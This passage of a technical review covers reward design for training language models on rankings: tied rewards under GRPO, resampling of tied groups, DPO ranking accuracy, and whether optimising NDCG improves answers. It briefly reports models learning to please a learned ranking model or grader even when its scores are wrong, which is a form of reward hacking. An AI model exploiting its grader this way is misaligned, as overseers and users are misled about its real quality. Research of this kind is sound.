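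*RRCM* (2026) reports a similar finding for a recommender that looks up information before answering. Its standard reward is divided into a few tiers based on the target's rank. An alternative reward used NDCG inside the top ten and a weak reward that kept changing with rank below it. Switching to this alternative changed NDCG by at most 0.0001, averaged over eight repetitions, and raised the share of lists with the target in the top ten by 0.0011.

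Gui and *GRAPE* (2025), a paper on rewriting search queries, reach opposite conclusions about continuous rewards. *GRAPE* argues that ranks make a steadier reward because similarity scores often bunch together and GRPO then magnifies meaningless differences between them. Gui worries about samples with identical ranks. Both concerns are reasonable because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Many implementations add a small constant such as 0.0001 to the standard deviation, but when one of four samples scores below three equal ones, this halves the advantages only if the gap is as small as 0.00023.

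*QueStER* (2025) uses SoftRank's smoothed NDCG as the reward for rewriting queries, so that a near miss gets a higher reward than a bad one. Where the smoothed curve is nearly flat, using the metric as a loss would give a gradient of almost zero. When it is used as a reward, GRPO can enlarge the slight differences that remain between rewards.

*RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) replaces a reward that only records a hit or a miss with the average score from the recommendation service's existing ranking model. Almost every answer then gets a different reward, but the language model learns to produce answers that the ranking model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong.

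Finer rewards can also require more computation. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) found that the densest reward it tested ranked first per update but last per token of computation. The cosine factor in Search-R3 avoids this problem because calculating one similarity takes almost no computation.

### How often rewards tie

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report the closest measurement for a ranking task in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. They trained models to answer Reddit requests with a list of 20 titles. Each title earns 1 if a person who replied to the request also named it and 0 otherwise, so the reward is a hit at each position rather than NDCG. The standard method, Rank-GRPO, checks the lists against one randomly chosen person's reply. The table gives the share of comparisons, each among eight sampled lists, in which every list earned the same reward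 before reinforcement learning began.

| Titles that count as hits | Films | Books | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those named by one person | 55% | 63% | 80% |
| Those named by anyone who replied | 12% | 22% | 38% |

With the pooled replies, models needed 25% to 53% of the training steps to match what the standard recipe achieved in 2,000. When Li and colleagues trained both versions on films until neither improved, the pooled version's recall was 0.14, 0.83 and 0.08 percentage points higher for models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Only the difference for the 4-billion-parameter model was statistically significant. Ties therefore seem to have slowed training more than they reduced final quality. But pooling also removed the noise from choosing a person at random, so the faster training can't be attributed to fewer ties alone.

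They also considered using the share of people who named each title as the reward. This reward has more distinct values, but when only one list in a group hits a title, and only one person in 40 named that title, the group's rewards have a tiny standard deviation. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so it treats the hit like one on a title everybody named. In one run with this reward, the model drifted far from its starting point after about 850 steps. Controlling the length of the lists prevented this in a later run on another model.

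Outside ranking, Liu, Qian and colleagues trained models to call software tools and found that only about 20% of prompts gave any signal (*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, 2026).

### Skipping and resampling tied groups

The best-known remedy comes from *DAPO* (2025), a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training models on mathematics. *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts with all 16 sampled answers correct kept growing during training, so fewer and fewer prompts in each batch contributed a gradient. The system therefore keeps sampling new prompts until the batch contains only groups with both right and wrong answers. Adding this step raised the score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50, the largest gain among the five changes tested. The changes were added one after another, so the eight points measure the effect of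 this step on top of the other four.

Filling a batch with only the prompts that give a signal requires extra sampling, as *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns. *DAPO* uses batches of 512 prompts, with about 8,200 answers. If only 20% of prompts gave a signal, filling a batch would take about 2,560 prompts and 41,000 answers. *DAPO* reports that total training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer steps and a few very long answers took up most of the sampling time anyway. Rankings are often short, so the second reason might not apply to a reranker.

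Liu and colleagues use a prompt's history to avoid some of the sampling. If all of a prompt's answers were correct in one pass over the data, the model still solved it in the next pass more than 80% of the time, so they leave such prompts out before generating any answers. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) train models to prove theorems. They store useful samples and update the model only once they have enough.

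For NDCG, the filter has to look for groups with equal rewards instead of all-right or all-wrong groups. It then skips a group in which every sample scores 1, which loses little, but also one in which every sample scores 0.548, where the prompt still has much to gain. Resampling moves the computation to other prompts without creating a gradient for the skipped one.

He and colleagues add a secondary reward for unusual proofs, but they first drop groups tied on the main reward, so the secondary reward never determines the direction of training alone. Search-R3, by contrast, relies on its secondary term exactly when ranks tie. Which choice is safer depends on whether a closer match to the right document is useful when that document already ranks first.

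*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines a cruder way to fill a tied group, which is to add invented samples with zero reward. If all eight answers in a group are correct, adding one such sample gives each answer an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight raises this to 0.97. The larger advantage does not improve performance. It raises the probability of all eight answers without distinguishing between them.

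### Harder lists

Changing the candidates can break ties that sampling can't. Suppose a model places the right document above any given rival 99% of the time, independently for each rival. With four rivals, all 16 samples put it first in 53% of groups. With 99 rivals, a single sample puts it first only 37% of the time, and all 16 almost never do. Gui also uses this method, enlarging the collection from 65,536 documents to a million during training. The documents' representations must then be kept up to date as the model changes, and Gui limits this work by recomputing only those near the right and misleading documents.

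Lists can also be too hard. If no sample ranks the right document in the top ten, NDCG@10 is zero for every sample in the group. Useful lists fall between these extremes, and a list that was suitable at the start may become too easy as the model learns.

Sampling more answers doesn't help when every item in a list has the same label, because every order then gets the same reward. Bailleux and colleagues found that grouping their original data by premise produced such lists, with an NDCG@5 of 1 for any order, so they built graded lists instead. *REARANK* (2025), which trains a model to reorder passages, draws passages at random and can end up with few or no relevant ones. It rescales NDCG@10 between the value of the initial order and the best attainable value. This shifts and scales all rewards within a group equally, so GRPO's normalisation cancels it unless other rewards are present. If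 a list has no relevant passages, no order is better than another, and discarding the list before training takes less compute than sampling answers to it.

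## Measurements on trained models: whether the order was learned and what further training does

A flat region does harm only if training leaves lists in it. A smoothed metric levels off on both sides of a tie. To see which side most pairs end up on, researchers can compute the probabilities a trained model assigns to responses with known labels, then compare the ranking by probability with the ranking by label.

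### How accurately trained models rank responses

The ranking accuracy of under 60% that Zhou and colleagues use to motivate DRPO comes from *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other. Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured it for 16 openly available models on six public preference datasets, with 1,000 examples from each. Preferred responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers a response's probability, so they also calculated the accuracy from the average probability per token.

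The table compares two models before and after preference training (Llama 2 with reinforcement learning, Tulu 2 with DPO). All figures are percentages. For UltraFeedback, the model has to put four responses in exactly the right order.

| Model | Anthropic conversations, whole response | Anthropic conversations, per token | Alpaca Farm, whole response | Alpaca Farm, per token | UltraFeedback, per token |
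|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.3 | 52.1 | 42.1 | 53.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 46.2 | 52.0 | 40.2 | 53.4 | 2.5 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 46.7 | 51.8 | 41.9 | 53.2 | 2.9 |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 46.1 | 51.4 | 42.1 | 53.4 | 2.7 |

Preference training changed each of these figures by less than 2 points. On UltraFeedback the models did worse than random ordering, which would get 4.2% of lists right if no labels tied. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, since a model almost never gives two responses the same probability. The one clear exception among the six datasets was a synthetic one, where Llama 2 scored about 94% per token both before and after preference training.

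By this measure, nearly half of all pairs and almost all lists of four are in the wrong order. A smoothed metric that sorts by log probability per token therefore starts with many misordered lists. If the metric is sharp, it gives almost no gradient to the misordered lists with wide gaps between scores.

The figures are less informative about metrics that use the DPO score. That score compares the trained model with the reference model, so the response with the higher score can have the lower probability under the trained model. Chen and colleagues measured probabilities because a model generates text from its probabilities, not from its ratios to a reference model.

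### A falling loss and an unchanged order

Let c be the log of the reference model's probability for the worse response divided by its probability for the better one. If c is positive, the reference model has the pair in the wrong order. The DPO gap is then

gap = β · (log [p(better) / p(worse)] + c).

The trained model has the right order when the logarithm is at least zero, so the gap must reach βc. Chen and colleagues express this as a condition on the DPO loss, which must be at most log(1 + e^(−βc)). Every pair starts at a loss of 0.693. With β at 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.474 if c is 5, 0.127 if c is 20, and 0.0067 if c is 50. A difference in length alone can produce such values of c. For example, if the preferred response has 29 more tokens than the other, and every token in both has probability one half, c is about 20.

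They then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's conversations and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe most fully, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had switched to the correct order by the time validation loss was lowest. The loss kept falling, mostly because the model widened the gaps on pairs it already ranked correctly. The DPO gap also grew on most pairs whose probabilities stayed in the wrong order.

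This makes the flat region for correctly ordered lists more important than it looks when a smoothed metric is built on DPO scores. If the reference model favours the wrong response by 20 in log-probability (c = 20), the pair needs a log-ratio lead of 20 before the probabilities switch order. At the settings Zhao and colleagues used on their small model, ApproxNDCG has almost no gradient left beyond a lead of about 4, whereas the logistic loss still has 24% of its starting gradient at a lead of 20. ApproxNDCG could therefore stall with every list in the right order by score but many still in the wrong order by probability.

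Chen and colleagues calculated that four published models would rank responses much more accurately if they fully optimised their objective on the true shares of raters preferring each response. Measured by whole-response probability, their median accuracy over different values of β would be between 93% and 99%, compared with actual accuracies of 40% to 42%. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, though, since a model could learn to classify responses well and still write badly.

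### Measurements since 2024

Trained models can exceed 60% accuracy. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback pairs and measured accuracy on held-out pairs. DPO reached between 65% and 82%, depending on the model. SimPO, which drops the reference model and sets a fixed target for how far the better response's log probability per token should exceed the worse one's, reached 78% to 84%.

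Measured ranking accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are tested. On the RM-Bench benchmark, a Llama 3 model trained with DPO ranked 91.6% of pairs correctly when the better response also had the better style, 57.4% when the styles were equally good, and 15.0% when the better response had the worse style. None of the four methods tested ranked more than 26% of this last group correctly on any model. Errors therefore seem to be concentrated in pairs where the better response has the worse style, and a high average accuracy can hide them.

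Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, measured the ordering of whole lists. They collected five responses per prompt from models of different strength, scored them with a reward model and discarded any list in which the rewards of two adjacent responses differed by less than 0.5. They trained on 1,675 lists and tested on 369, sorting the responses by log probability per token.

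| Model and training | Pairs in the right order | Best response first | All five in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 48.6% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ListMLE on DPO scores | 52.2% | 24.7% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reverse-KL method | 56.6% | 27.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 67.9% | 29.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ListMLE on DPO scores | 68.5% | 30.5% | 4.4% |
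| Qwen2.5-7B, reverse-KL method | 69.8% | 29.8% | 5.1% |

Even with the reverse-KL method, which the researchers developed themselves, about 95% of the lists contain at least one error. Near-equal labels can't be the reason, because the filter removed them. The best response comes first in only about 30% of lists, so the errors aren't confined to the bottom, where they would barely affect NDCG. However, the training set was small, and each model trained on it for only one epoch.

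### Whether wrong pairs deserve more effort

If the missing gradient on wrongly ordered pairs lowers the quality of a model's answers, giving those pairs more weight should help. Two research groups started from the finding that DPO rarely corrects such pairs and drew opposite conclusions.

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives less weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. It multiplies the DPO loss by p^0.05, where p = σ(gap). For a pair wrong by a score gap of 10, this cuts the gradient from almost 1 to 0.30. The gradient is largest for pairs wrong by about 2 and falls off on both sides, somewhat like the gradient of a heavily smoothed metric. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, the method raised the win rate from 48.2% to 54.7% for a Llama 3 model and from 20.6% to 22.5% for a Mistral model. A variant that gave wrong pairs more weight did worse than DPO.

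The variant that stresses wrong pairs multiplies the loss by (1 − p), a much stronger factor than FocalPO's. If one pair is wrong by 0.5 and another is right by 0.5, DPO gives the wrong pair 1.65 times the gradient of the right one. The ratio is 1.57 in FocalPO and 2.43 in the other variant. The change from 1.65 to 1.57 seems too small to explain a gain of six points, so differences in tuning may have contributed.

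Deng and colleagues give wrong pairs more weight by adding a margin to the logistic loss for any pair whose lead is below the batch average. The margin grows the further the pair falls below that average. Pairs above the average get no margin, although the logistic loss still increases their lead slightly. The length-corrected win rate rose from 22.0% with SimPO to 26.4% on one Llama 3 model and from 44.7% to 46.1% on another. Average accuracy on RM-Bench rose by only 0.6 to 1.7 points.

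Both groups could be right, because they sort by different scores. In FocalPO every pair starts tied, so a pair can be badly wrong only if training has moved it the wrong way, which might indicate a mistaken label. With log probability per token, a pair can be wrong because the original model favoured the worse response, in which case training harder on that pair would correct a real error.

### The case for training past the correct order

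A narrow lead in training may not hold on new text, as Rolínek and colleagues argued for image retrieval. Suppose the lead on a new prompt equals the lead in training plus normally distributed noise with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 5 in log-ratio. A training lead of 4 would then stay positive 79% of the time, and a lead of 10 would do so 98% of the time.

Labels can also record how strong a preference is. Chen and colleagues prove that if a share a of raters prefers the better response, perfectly optimised DPO gives it a log-ratio lead of

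(1/β) · log [a / (1 − a)].

With β at 0.1, the lead should be about 4 for a 60% majority, 14 for an 80% majority and unlimited for a unanimous preference. ApproxNDCG at the settings above stops increasing the lead at roughly 4 in every case, because NDCG depends only on the order. DPO makes the opposite error when the data record a single rater's choice, since it treats that choice as unanimous and keeps increasing the lead. On this view, the right lead depends on the pair, and neither objective can determine it from order alone.

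*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that DPO's results depend mainly on the absolute quality of the preferred responses and much less on that of the rejected ones. Replacing a mediocre preferred response with an excellent one leaves the order of the pair, and so its NDCG, unchanged. The finding is a reason to put better responses in the lists, but it gives little guidance on how far apart to push their scores.

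Direct evidence that wider gaps help is mixed. SimPO, which uses a fixed margin, had higher accuracy than DPO on unfamiliar prompts (91.1% against 76.2% for one Llama 3 model), but it also changes the score. In a more direct test, Deng and colleagues removed the rule that gives no margin to pairs that already had a wide gap, so the loss pushed harder on those pairs. On an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, the length-corrected win rate rose from 46.1% to 48.6%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 7.2 to 6.7. On a model without that tuning, the win rate fell from 26.3% to 22.3%.

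### The case for stopping

The gap between two responses can widen while both become less probable. Suppose the log-ratio of the better response falls to −10 and that of the worse one to −30. The gap is 20, and with β at 0.1 the DPO loss is only 0.127, but the model now gives the better response about 1/22,000 of its original probability. The lost probability has to go to other texts, and the list doesn't show whether those texts are any good.

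The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, describes this problem, noting that DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses, especially when the two responses in a pair are nearly identical. After trying several methods, the developers chose DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty whenever the preferred response becomes less probable than under the reference model. Because the penalty directly addresses the falling probability, it can help whether or not training stops once the order is correct.

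Deng and colleagues found a related pattern when they increased β, which in their method scales both the score and the margin. As β grew, the differences between the responses' probabilities became more sharply concentrated, but the typical probability of the preferred responses fell. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose until β was about 3 and then declined.

Chen and colleagues found the clearest sign of overtraining. They saved Pythia 2.8B at several points in one pass of DPO training and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses at each point. Early on, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting values, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling too, so someone watching only the loss would have seen no reason to stop. In a second experiment, they varied the influence of the reference model in the loss,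 and accuracy and win rate moved together only when that influence was strong. They suspect that widening the gaps too much damages writing abilities the model learned before preference training.

An objective that levels off early could limit this damage. Two methods from Haldar and colleagues allow an indirect comparison. The total-variation method applies the logistic function itself to each response's DPO score, so its gradient fades when a score moves far from zero in either direction. With five responses, it pushes the top three up and the bottom two down on balance. In the reverse-KL method, the downward push on worse responses never fades, and the upward push on a better response grows if that response's probability falls.

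On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reverse-KL method put 56.6% of pairs in the right order, compared with 55.4% for the total-variation method. But the total-variation method won 81.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the untrained model, while reverse KL won 70.1%. It also won more often than reverse KL on two Llama models, but less often on a Gemma model. A gradient that fades in both directions evidently doesn't prevent good results, though here it fades slowly. With β at 0.1, the slope is still 79% of its peak for a response whose log-ratio has moved by 10.

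### Training on questions the model already answers correctly

When every sampled answer to a question is correct, a reward for correctness gives no gradient. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, tried to learn from such questions by ranking the correct answers by quality. They kept only questions that Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered correctly in all eight attempts, and scored the answers in four ways:

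- The model compared its own answers in pairs.
- A larger model, Qwen3-30B, made the same comparisons.
- Answers scored higher if the model was less uncertain, on average, about each next token (low entropy).
- A random number served as a control.

They trained with DPO on the best and worst answers, and with σ-RRHF, a hinge loss on log probability per token. The hinge has no margin, so it is flat once a pair is in the right order, but a second term always raises the probability of the best answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new problems, including some the model could not yet solve reliably.

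| Training | Scoring | Long sums | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.63 | 67.83 |
| Imitation of correct answers | – | 19.38 | 68.10 |
| DPO | Own judgement | 13.97 | 69.34 |
| DPO | Low entropy | 16.28 | 71.17 |
| DPO | Qwen3-30B | – | 75.52 |
| DPO | Random | – | 67.74 |
| σ-RRHF | Own judgement | 21.16 | 55.43 |
| σ-RRHF | Low entropy | 29.25 | 70.50 |
| σ-RRHF | Qwen3-30B | – | 70.29 |
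| σ-RRHF | Random | – | 64.57 |

Breaking ties at random did not help DPO and made σ-RRHF worse than no training. A gradient is therefore useful only if the new order contains information. On GSM8K, the model's own judgements were worse than uninformative, since they correlated at −0.2 with those of Qwen3-30B. Fitting the full ranking from these judgements with σ-RRHF lowered the score by 12 points, while DPO, which uses only two answers per question, still raised it slightly. Ranking answers by low entropy agreed better with Qwen3-30B, with a correlation of 0.56.

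The results don't settle whether a ranking loss should keep training the model once the order is correct. The hinge loss, which stops then, did best on sums, and DPO, which continues, did best on school mathematics, but the two methods also differ in the scores they use and in the imitation term. The benefit of training on rankings may be smaller for models that have already had more fine-tuning. On the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B, DPO with Qwen3-30B's rankings raised the GSM8K score only from 84.32% to 84.44%, and training towards low entropy lowered it to 82.13%.

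Hiss and colleagues create a new order among answers that the old labels treated as equal, rather than widening the gaps in an order the model has already learned. Their gains are therefore better evidence for finer labels than for longer training on the same ones.

### NDCG and win rate across checkpoints

Improving NDCG matters only if models that order answers better also give better answers. Zhou and colleagues saved their DRPO models at intervals during training and measured each one's NDCG, ranking accuracy and win rate according to a reward model. The table gives the correlation between each pair of measures, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

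| Measures | Qwen1.5-0.5B | Qwen1.5-1.8B |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG and win rate | 0.952 | 0.844 |
| Ranking accuracy and win rate | 0.949 | 0.807 |
| NDCG and ranking accuracy | 0.994 | 0.977 |

NDCG follows the win rate only slightly more closely than plain ranking accuracy does. The published p-values imply about eight checkpoints per model, too few to tell correlations of 0.952 and 0.949 apart. (The p-value for NDCG and win rate on the larger model, printed as 0.00084, should be 0.0084 if that run also had eight checkpoints.)

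The correlations reported by Zhou and colleagues cannot establish their conclusion that optimising NDCG can improve win rates. Successive checkpoints of one run are not independent, and any two quantities that improve during training will correlate across them. The win rate would probably also correlate with the number of training steps. In addition, the reward model that decided the wins appears to be the same DeBERTa model that graded the training lists, so NDCG and win rate could both have risen only because the trained model was learning what that grader scores highly.

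The correlation can also change sign, as Chen and colleagues found for ranking accuracy when they followed a model further from its starting point. Comparing different methods after equal training avoids the shared upward trend. Among the four methods that Haldar and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two that ranked best also had the highest win rates, but the one that ranked better of the two had the lower win rate. They did not report NDCG, and the methods differ in other ways besides how well they rank.

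A direct test would be to train several copies of one model on the same lists for the same number of steps, keeping them equally far from the reference model and varying only how strongly the loss rewards correct order. If the copies with higher NDCG on new lists also wrote better answers, according to a judge not used for the labelling, that would be evidence that improving the order improves the answers.
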